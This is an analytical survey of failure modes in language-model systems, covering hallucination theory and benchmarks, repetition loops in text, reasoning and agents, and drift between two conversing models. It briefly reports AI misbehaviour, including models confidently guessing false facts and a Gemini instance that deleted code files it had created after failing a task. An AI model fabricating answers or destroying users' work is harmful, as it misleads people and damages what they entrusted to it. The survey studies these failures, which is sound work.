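*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, November 2025) presents a taxonomy much like MAST, but one that is not based on traces. It lists 15 failure modes in three groups: reasoning, input and context, and system and operation. The list covers several problems that MAST leaves out but that engineers who run commercial systems have to deal with, including hallucination, overconfidence, hidden instructions from attackers, and the loss of quality when a company switches to a cheaper model.

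Vinay drew the modes from existing literature and did not test them on traces or with raters. The evidence for each entry depends on the works it cites, and nine of the 15 entries cite MAST. Some of these citations are sound, since MAST did find agents that failed to ask for clarification or lost track of a conversation. Others overstate what MAST shows. Vinay cites it for hallucination, which Cemri and colleagues chose not to classify. Vinay also cites it, along with two other works, for the statement that broad training "presents distinct challenges" in unfamiliar fields. Cemri and colleagues use those words, but to describe the difficulty of building the dataset.

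The grouping has even less support. Vinay puts looping among the reasoning failures, which are supposed to arise inside the model even when its instructions are correct, and cites MAST's "step repetition" as an example. MAST classifies the same failure as a problem of system design. Neither category fits every case, but the Qwen runs count against Vinay's. The failure appeared in 96 runs with one framework and 35 with the other, and a fault wholly inside the model should not depend so much on the framework.

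The list may still be useful as a testing checklist. A team about to release a customer-service agent could check whether it had tested for each of the 15 problems. But the team could not use the list to decide which problem to tackle first, because there is no information on how often each occurs.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also starts from the literature, but then applies its categories to public evidence from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. It records whether a failure came from the agent, an outside tool or the interaction between them. This is useful to a team with limited time. If an agent keeps calling a payment service because the service never confirms the payment, the people who run the service may be the ones who can fix it.

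## Hallucination under measurement

The LLM judge in the MCP-Atlas tests attributed 4.1% of the agents' failures to hallucinated facts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators who work from public information, reports a hallucination rate of 4% for a system that answers from a curated set of documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

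These figures measure different things. The MCP-Atlas figure is a share of failed tasks, while Argon's is a share of the factual questions the model did not get right. As a share of all the questions, Argon's figure would be about 2%. The survey describes its 4% as a minimum, since the documents were well chosen and nobody had tried planting false ones among them. More than twenty papers in the survey name hallucination as the main threat to reliability, but the 4% figure was the only measurement in a system built for such investigations.

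### Contradicting a source and contradicting the world

Suppose a council report says that a bridge closed in March for repairs, and a chatbot has to summarise it.

| What the output does | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradicts the supplied source | The summary says the bridge closed in May |
| Adds something the source does not support | The summary says the bridge opened in 1931, which the report never mentions |
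| Contradicts the world | With no document to work from, the chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia |

Researchers who study summaries call a contradiction of the source "intrinsic" and an unsupported addition "extrinsic". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Under that definition the 1931 date is a hallucination only if it is wrong, whereas in a study of summaries it counts even if it is right.

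"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a miscount as its example of an intrinsic hallucination. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. The paper's extrinsic example is Adam Kalai's birthday. The same model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, even though the prompt said to answer only if it knew.

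An annotator therefore has to judge both whether the source supports a statement and whether the statement is true. If the council's report gives the wrong month and the chatbot corrects it, the summary is true but contradicts its source. Without a rule for such cases, some annotators would mark this as a hallucination and others would not. Checking the truth also takes research beyond reading the source, so an annotator who looks things up may label the same summary differently from one who doesn't.

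Annotators can also agree that something is a hallucination but disagree about its type. Suppose two annotators check 100 statements and each marks 35 as hallucinations, with 30 marked by both. They agree on 90 statements overall, which gives a κ of 0.78. If they then choose the same type for only 20 of the 30, and each uses the three types equally often, κ for the type is 0.50. A study that published only the 0.78 would make the type labels look more reliable than they are.

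### Why training leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors. They start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text, and show that the model will make some mistakes even if the text contains none.

They compare writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, so they are true, and half are errors picked at random. The model can take this test if someone reads off the probability it gives each statement. A statement passes as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

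error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own output is wrong, and the misclassification rate is how often it fails the test. |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| line and the share of the training text that does.

To prove the bound, suppose the model accepts a fraction *f* of the possible errors, meaning it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|. Together, those errors make up more than *f* of what the model writes. Suppose it also rejects a fraction *g* of the valid statements. If the model is well calibrated, about *g* of its output consists of statements with a probability of 1/|E| or less. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them, and the rest must be errors. The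 total error rate is therefore at least *f* + *g*, minus |V|/|E| and any calibration error. Valid statements and errors each make up half the test, so *f* + *g* is twice the misclassification rate.

This matters for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern connects a name with a date. A model cannot tell whether a birthday is correct if it never saw that birthday in training. But it has learned how often people state birthdays, and it will state them at about the same rate for people who don't appear in its training data.

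How often a model gets facts wrong depends on how many of them are rare in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species there, the next butterfly caught has roughly a one in five chance of belonging to a species not yet in the net.

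The 20% figure leaves out further terms that the full theorem subtracts, which shrink as the training collection grows. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18.9% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million. An earlier proof by two members of the team, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered only arbitrary facts of this kind and left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

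Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would imitate ordinary text very poorly, and pretraining rewards good imitation.

### Why grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and accurate, yet it often still fails to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a wild guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this rule. The tenth, WildBench, has a scoring guide that may rank "I don't know"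 below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold *t* should therefore set k/(1 + k) equal to *t*, which gives

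k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that is a slip, since 2 points would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. Its confidence in its answers is 95% for 60 of them and 30% for the other 40, and these figures match how often the answers are correct.

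| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 69 | −24 |
| Answer only the 60 | 57 | 3 | 57 | 48 |

The usual grading puts the guesser 12 points ahead. The penalty puts it 72 points behind.

Researchers had proposed penalties for wrong answers before. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold, so that a model can adjust to it, and that the main benchmarks should include the penalties, instead of leaving them to separate hallucination tests. A developer has little reason to train for a specialist test if doing so lowers the model's scores on more widely followed benchmarks.

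### Doubts about the incentive account

A penalty for wrong answers works only if a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A model with 95% confidence in a false date will answer unless the penalty is at least 19 points. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Further training can therefore weaken the match between confidence and accuracy that the penalty depends on.

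The paper also offers no experiment on the cause. It proves that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading, a result its authors admit is trivial, but this does not establish that models guess for that reason. A developer could test this by training two copies of one model, penalising wrong answers in only one, and comparing how often each invents an answer. Models that compete on the same leaderboards differ greatly in how often they guess, so the leaderboards cannot be the whole explanation, and developers evidently have some freedom to train for caution despite them.

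A guess is useful in some work. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt at new code can be worth having even if it might fail. A programmer who can run the code straight away loses a few seconds on a bad attempt. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, where a low threshold might be sensible. The formula allows for a low threshold, but someone has to choose it. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does. Because that harm varies too much between users for this to be practical, they settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but stated openly.

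The scheme works poorly for long answers. If a biography contains 40 statements and one is false, grading the whole biography as an error treats it the same as one with 30 false statements. Replying "I don't know" would lose the 39 true statements. A careful writer would leave out the doubtful detail or flag it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

### What the AA-Omniscience rate counts

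*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the test behind Argon's 4%. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no web search or other tools, and are told that not answering is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

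Short answers like these leave less room for argument than a summary does. Jackson and colleagues compared several grading models with manual human grading and chose the one that matched it best, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They define the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. They interpret wrong answers as guesses, although the test cannot distinguish a guess from a false belief. For example, a model that answered 28.0 because it had learned that figure from a faulty web page would not be guessing.

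The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that it removed questions that had become too easy, so net scores from 2025 are not comparable with these figures from autumn 2026. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
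|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | about 65–79% | about 12–20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The approximate figures are calculated from others that the company published. It gives each model a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable 5.2 scored 67 with 79% right, so it got about 12% wrong. Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a rate of 50%, so it must have got about 65% right. Astra's accuracy was second to Fable 5.2's, so it was between about 65% and 79%.

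The last column is closer to what users experience, and it can rank models differently from the hallucination rate. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 5.9% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 11% gives wrong answers to 6.6%, because there are six times as many questions it doesn't answer correctly. The two Gemini models have the lowest figures in both columns, but Opus 5.5 makes more mistakes than Fable 5.2 despite having a lower hallucination rate.

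A model's rate can even rise because it has learned something. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong and skips 30, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 30 it skipped, it still makes the same 30 mistakes, but its rate rises to 100% because it no longer skips any questions. A milder form of this effect may partly explain the difference between Argon and Carbon. Carbon got 10 points more of the questions right, yet its rate was nearly three times as high. New knowledge doesn't explain the whole increase, because wrong answers also rose from about 2% of all questions to about 5%.

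Each model's rate is also based on a different set of questions, because it depends only on those the model could not answer, which were 21% for Fable 5.2 and 52% for Argon. The questions that a very knowledgeable model cannot answer may be the ones on which a plausible wrong answer is hardest to recognise.

The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before answering, also makes a large difference. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that "high" is Argon's highest setting, so comparing it with Claude at "max" may be fairer than it looks.

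Developers' own tests can give very different results. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the model's performance. The same model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%. Both rates can be accurate, because AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions, models can't search for answers, and the rate excludes correct answers from the calculation.

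### Rewarding caution on a leaderboard

A rate alone would be easy to game, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. The third-lowest rate on the current board, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name. The net score is harder to game, but it can still reward refusal. It subtracts one point for a wrong answer, the penalty for a threshold of 50%, and gives nothing for a refusal. Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 test scored above zero, so a program that always refused would have come fourth. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

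Artificial Analysis has since done part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the weights for the Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models that people follow. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and avoiding hallucination counts for another 5%. A developer can now improve a model's position in the ranking by training it to admit ignorance.

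The formula can lower the scores of the most accurate models when they learn a new answer. A model that answers 1,000 questions as Fable 5.2 would gets about 790 right and 120 wrong, and skips 90. If it learns the answer to one question that it used to skip, its accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, but its hallucination rate rises from 57.1% to 57.4%. Even at half the weight, the rise in the hallucination rate outweighs the gain in accuracy, so the model's index score falls very slightly. Using the share of all questions that a model gets wrong would avoid this, since a new right answer could not raise that share.

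### One symptom with several causes

The statistical theory treats every hallucination as a failure to separate valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues list several causes of this failure, which require different fixes.

| Failure | Likely cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| An invented birthday | The fact is rare in the training text or missing from it | A search, or saying "I don't know" |
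| Three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | The model reads text in chunks, such as "EEP", instead of letters | Spelling the word out step by step |
| A popular myth | The training text contains it | Correcting the model in later training |
| The wrong month in a summary | The model had the right month but did not use it | Checking the summary against its source |

The evidence is strongest for the miscount. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word, while DeepSeek-V3 does not. The two models may differ in other ways, but a search engine would help little with counting letters, and written reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the model never saw. Rewarding "I don't know" might stop both wrong answers, but the model would still be unable to count the letters.

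Researchers are also starting to measure separately the failures that a single hallucination rate combines. *KGHaluBench* (2026) first checks whether a model's answer broadly fits the person or thing it was asked about, and only then checks the individual facts. The first check catches a model that lacks basic knowledge of the subject and describes the wrong person, while the second catches one that describes the right person but lacks detailed knowledge and gives the wrong birthplace.

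*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests models on documents supplied with the questions. It separates errors made when the documents held the answer from fabrications about things that do not exist. With the shortest documents, GLM-4.5 fabricated nothing but got 5.3% of the questions wrong, all of them questions the documents could answer. That version of the test had the fewest questions about non-existent things, which makes the lack of fabrications less impressive. With longer documents, Granite-4-Tiny fabricated answers to 96.3% of the questions about non-existent things. The paper excludes mistakes in combining facts from several documents, on the grounds that they mix misreading with faulty calculation.

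Hallucination is therefore better understood as several conditions that share a symptom, even if grading that rewards guessing makes more than one of them worse. *Psychopathia Machinalis* sorts hallucinations by subject, but sorting them by cause helps a buyer decide which test to trust. A law firm whose assistant misreads contracts would learn little from AA-Omniscience, which gives models no documents to read. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, checks each piece of work against its source documents and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination.

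## Repetition and loops under experiment

The word "loop", like "hallucination", describes a symptom with several causes. It covers at least four kinds of failure, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

| What repeats | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Text | Google's Gemini writes "I am a disgrace" 86 times |
| Reasoning before an answer | A small model keeps re-deriving one fact about a maths puzzle |
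| An agent's actions | An email agent answers messages it has already answered |
| An exchange between two models | Two copies of Claude drift into mutual thanks and silence |

The Gemini case is the most widely reported. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* (2025) covers reports from June to early August 2025 that the chatbot repeatedly produced statements of self-loathing during tasks. In PC Gamer's (2025) example, Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a coding bug, called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and the universe, and then repeated itself 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" but did not say what caused it. According to Windows Central (2025), Google DeepMind made interim updates while it worked on a permanent fix.

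### How repeated text feeds itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, and adds it to the context, the text it reads before picking again. A loop can develop in three steps:

1. The model writes a sentence that is already in the context.
2. When it next reaches the start of that sentence, the context holds two examples of how the sentence goes on, so the same words get a higher probability.
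3. The model writes the sentence again, which adds a third example and raises the probability further.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeatedly put the same sentence into a language model's context. The probability of a word in the sentence rose almost steadily with the number of earlier copies.

Suppose each cycle leads to another with probability *r*. The chance of at least one more cycle is *r*, the chance of at least two is *r*², and so on, so the expected number of further cycles is

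r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

This gives 9 further cycles at *r* = 0.9 and 99 at *r* = 0.99. A very small change in the model's confidence can make that difference. For a repeated sentence of 20 tokens, *r* is about 0.90 if the model picks each token with probability 0.995, and about 0.99 if that probability is 0.9995.

In practice *r* rises as the copies accumulate. Suppose it is 0.5 for the first further cycle, 0.8 for the second, 0.95 for the third and 0.99 from then on. Most such loops (62%) would end before the third further cycle, but the average would still be about 39 cycles because the rest go on for so long. Loops are therefore much easier to stop in the first few cycles than later.

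The way a program picks tokens also affects repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that always aiming for the most likely text produces poor writing. They proposed nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the smallest group of tokens that together hold most of the probability. Another setting, temperature, controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so a loop continues as long as the most likely token is the one that repeats the text.

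Temperature can strongly affect how long a loop lasts. The expected number of further cycles, r/(1 − r), is also the odds of continuing. If each cycle depends on one choice between continuing and leaving, a temperature of *T* raises those odds to the power 1/*T*. Odds of 9 to 1 at temperature 1 become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5, so the expected number of further cycles grows from 9 to 81.

However, random sampling does not always prevent loops. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at temperature 0.7 in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026). The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans". The numbering continued correctly to 88, so a program that looked only for identical lines would have missed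 the loop.

Models probably learn some of this repetition from their training text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and in the output. They also greatly reduced repetition in the output by reducing the models' attention to repeated words during training, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation.

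### Reasoning that goes in circles

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them more room to repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if the same passage of about 30 words appeared in it at least 20 times.

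| Model (size in billions of weights) | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (1.5) | 76% |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (32) | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, trained on QwQ's reasoning (1.5) | 30% |
| QwQ (32) | 4% |

A student model that had learned its teacher's reasoning perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the loops to errors in learning, and they suggest two ways such errors could cause loops.

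In the first, the right next step is hard to recognise but going back is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time. A student that cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones gives each of the five 14%. Going back still has 30%, so it is the most likely choice, and at temperature 0 the student goes back every time. The same would happen if the student confused the right step with just two others.

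The other mechanism needs only small errors. If several routes are equally good, a student model may assign one a slightly higher probability, and it tends to repeat this error whenever it returns to the choice. At temperature 0 it therefore takes that route repeatedly, even after the route has failed.

Pipis and colleagues demonstrated both mechanisms by training small models from scratch to find paths through an artificial network. Real models are much harder to analyse, but OpenThinker3 produced loops of both sorts. In a puzzle about sorting letters into two-letter words, it kept re-deriving how each word is formed, then began repeating a single statement. Its teacher model made progress when it took over just before that point. In a puzzle about divisibility, OpenThinker3 repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Only the first loop looks like a problem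 of finding the next step, since in the second the model kept reasoning forward from its mistake.

Raising the temperature largely removed the loops in real models, but the small student models still wrote longer answers than their teacher. In the artificial network, random choices let a model with the first kind of error leave its loops, but it still had not learned the correct route. At temperature 1 it took an average of 67 steps, while a perfect learner needed 25.

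*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, such as an endless string of digits, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before reasoning training | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after reasoning training | 18.9% | 10.4% |
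| Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Even these two kinds of loop seem to have different origins, because in the two Qwen3-8B rows only statement loops became more common with reasoning training. Duan and colleagues trace numerical loops to long calculations that fill the recent context with similar digits. Statement loops tend to come after the model gets stuck and retries the problem, writing "Wait" or "But" more and more often. Its sentences start to repeat in meaning before they repeat word for word.

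Duan and colleagues also found that the model's attention to its own latest repetitions increased during a loop, which fits the three steps above. They conclude that this attention drives the loop, but the repeated text could also have caused the increase in attention. To tell which explanation is right, they would have to reduce the attention mid-loop and see whether the loop stopped.

A model's measured loop rate can vary with the test, the sampling settings and the definition of a loop. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 37% of AIME answers at temperature 0. Under Duan and colleagues' less strict sampling settings, it looped in about 7% of AIME 2025 answers and 50% of LoopBench answers. The two teams also defined loops differently.

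### Why agents repeat actions

An agent can repeat an action because it has lost the record of doing it. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. They took 300 histories from partly finished tasks and made two versions of each, one with the agent's latest tool call and its result and one without. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of trials with the record and 48.8% without it.

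A model is more likely to write a sentence again when its recent history contains earlier copies of it, but less likely to issue a command again when that history shows it has already done so. Deleting recent history might therefore stop a chatbot from repeating a sentence but cause an agent to redo its work.

Agents lose such records in ordinary use, because developers often have them summarise their history to save space. Chen and colleagues counted a run as looping if the agent made the same call twice and got the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% when it summarised anything over 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048. Lost records cannot explain the loops in runs with the full history. About a quarter of the summarised runs also repeated a call that was still in the context word for word.

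The definition counts some sensible behaviour as looping, such as when an agent checks twice whether a long job has finished and finds both times that it has not.

An agent can also keep going because nobody told it when to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, and it repeatedly answered the same messages. They first had it devise a way to track its replies, and eventually told it to answer only unread mail.

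Sometimes the rule is missing from the program around the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for paths that could call a model or tool without an effective limit. Their software reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, the program called the model again whenever the model requested another web search, with no limit on the number of searches. The scan found such faults in real code but did not measure how often they cause runaway tasks.

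An uninformative error message is a third possible cause. If a tool returns only "failed", the agent has almost the same information as before, so it is likely to make the same choice. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that called a tool named "give_up" twice, each time giving the reason that the system was unresponsive. An engineer could test this explanation by replacing the message with one that names the fault, such as a missing file, and counting the repeated calls.

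### Two models in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes 200 conversations between two copies of the model, each 30 turns long, with open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with emoji (2,725 spirals in one transcript) or near-empty messages.

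The set-up partly explains this drift. The copies had no task and, in the main experiment, no way to leave. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks but without the emoji and silence. But the lack of a task is not the whole cause, because the same drift appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a task or role.

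Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to an image generator repeatedly copying its own pictures until they become caricatures. On this view, each copy of Claude needs only a slight leaning towards warmth or philosophy, which the other copy returns and strengthens. If so, the topic should depend on the model's leanings, and a later round of the test fits that. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), while Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (about 50%). Pairing Claude with another company's model would test more directly whether the drift needs two partners with the same leaning.

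A long exchange between agents is not necessarily a loop. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a question. The agents continued for about an hour before stopping on their own, and in that time they designed a protocol for working together. The researchers staged this exchange after a false alarm in which an owner saw what looked like an endless exchange between two agents and shut one down, when in fact a person had been prompting them every few messages.

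### Remedies

A common remedy for repeated text is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of any token the model has already used. But good text also repeats tokens. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong penalty of 1.30 on one Gemma model, 22 of 30 attempts at a program ran to the maximum length, with worsening syntax. The model avoided the real command `writeln!`, which it had already used, and invented `writable!` instead. It also wrote "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 left the code intact and reduced some loops, but not reliably.

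Lazaridis and colleagues instead changed the model itself. They altered a few of its internal units, called neurons, and tested the edits on new prompts and random seeds. Across four Gemma models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. The single-neuron edit in their title removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to choose it, but only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 answers on new material.

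Such edits may also suppress useful repetition. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified internal features that cause endless repetition in Qwen models, but found that normal repetition depends on the same features. Its developers therefore decided not to suppress them in training.

Removing the repetition does not give the model what it was missing. When allowed to write longer answers, the two larger Gemma models often moved from exact repetition to endless self-correction. One used thousands of tokens revisiting the title of a single television episode. In a related test on Qwen3.5-4B, a training method removed every detected loop from 400 answers, but only 189 of them ended naturally.

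Duan and colleagues tested a program that predicts circular reasoning by monitoring the model's internal state for the change that precedes a statement loop. It caught 64–76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat, but raised false alarms in 24–34% of normal answers. The false alarms are a serious problem if loops are rare. If 50 answers in 1,000 would loop, then at the rates for one of the Qwen models (76% and 28%), the program would catch 38 of them and interrupt 266 normal answers. It might still be useful if an alarm only prompted the model to try another approach.

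Repeated actions are easier to detect, because a program can compare commands exactly. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps a fingerprint of each of its last 20 calls. It catches a loop within three repetitions and can pause to ask the user whether to continue. The system in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the agent a reminder after five identical calls in a row and stops the run after eight identical failures. The second system would miss an agent that alternated between two failing commands, because any different call restarts the count, but the first should catch it. Neither would interrupt an agent that was correctly renaming 500 different files, whereas Tembine's redundancy formula would flag it and a cap on the number of steps might stop it halfway.

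Blocking repeated calls does not make the agent choose better. When Chen and colleagues blocked these calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as without the block. Their remedy, DeLoop, trains the model on its past loops. It treats the repeated call as the wrong choice and the first later call that is different and non-repeating as the right one, so nobody has to label the examples.

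| Qwen3-8B on CodeGym | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summarised history | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summarised, with repeated calls blocked | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Summarised, with DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

DeLoop nearly eliminated the loops but hardly changed the number of tasks solved. The agent with its full history looped almost five times as often and solved more tasks. Looping therefore cannot be the main reason that this small model fails, even though runs with loops failed more often than runs without (85% against 68%). Difficult tasks may cause both the loops and the failures. The training did help a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which solved 44.8% of tasks instead of 37.7%.

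Shorter runs also explain some of the drop in loops, since an agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to repeat one. Before training, the average run had 15 steps, and only about 4 were repeated calls. Training cut more than 10 steps from the average run, so the model had learned to finish or give up sooner as well as to avoid repeats.

The remedies for the other cases were much simpler. The email agent needed a clearer instruction, the unlimited web searches needed a limit in the code, and the two copies of Claude needed a way to leave.

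### One name for several conditions

*Psychopathia Machinalis* would classify many of these cases as Obsessive-Computational Disorder, which it attributes to training that over-rewards long and thorough answers. That could partly explain statement loops, since they were much more common in Qwen3-8B after reasoning training. It cannot explain the behavior of a program with no limit on its searches. The proposed treatment, retraining on corrected reasoning, also does not suit an agent whose summary left out what it had already done.

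A single agent can also repeat its actions without repeating its reasoning. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that "Model F" made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, but did not tend to get stuck in loops of thought, as measured by the similarity of consecutive reasoning steps. An evaluator who recorded only the disorder would miss that difference. Similarly, the pilot study's Auto-GPT vignette could be diagnosed without knowing why the agent kept going.

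The psychiatric name fits best when an agent concludes in its reasoning that the job is done but plans another check to be safe. A plain name such as "needless rechecking", or MAST's "step repetition", describes this just as well.

Plain descriptions can also leave out too much. Kilpatrick's term "infinite looping bug" identified Gemini's repetition as a fault, but omitted that it followed failed attempts at a task and that the repeated text was self-criticism. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes a June example in which Gemini wrote that it could no longer be trusted and then deleted the code files it had created. The deletion mattered more to that user than the repetition, and users could not have predicted it from either "looping bug" or "obsessive".

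## Groupthink in groups of models

An evaluator can find a loop in one agent's transcript, but has to compare several agents to tell how a group went wrong. In the earlier arithmetic example, at least three processes could have led four agents to the same wrong answer.

| Process | In the arithmetic example | What an evaluator has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | All four agents make the same mistake on their own | Each agent's answer before the discussion |
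| Yielding to peers | One agent has the right answer and drops it after reading the others' | One agent's answers before and after the discussion |
| Unshared evidence | One agent knows that a figure in the problem is wrong but never mentions it, or mentions it once and lets it go | What each agent knew and what it told the others |

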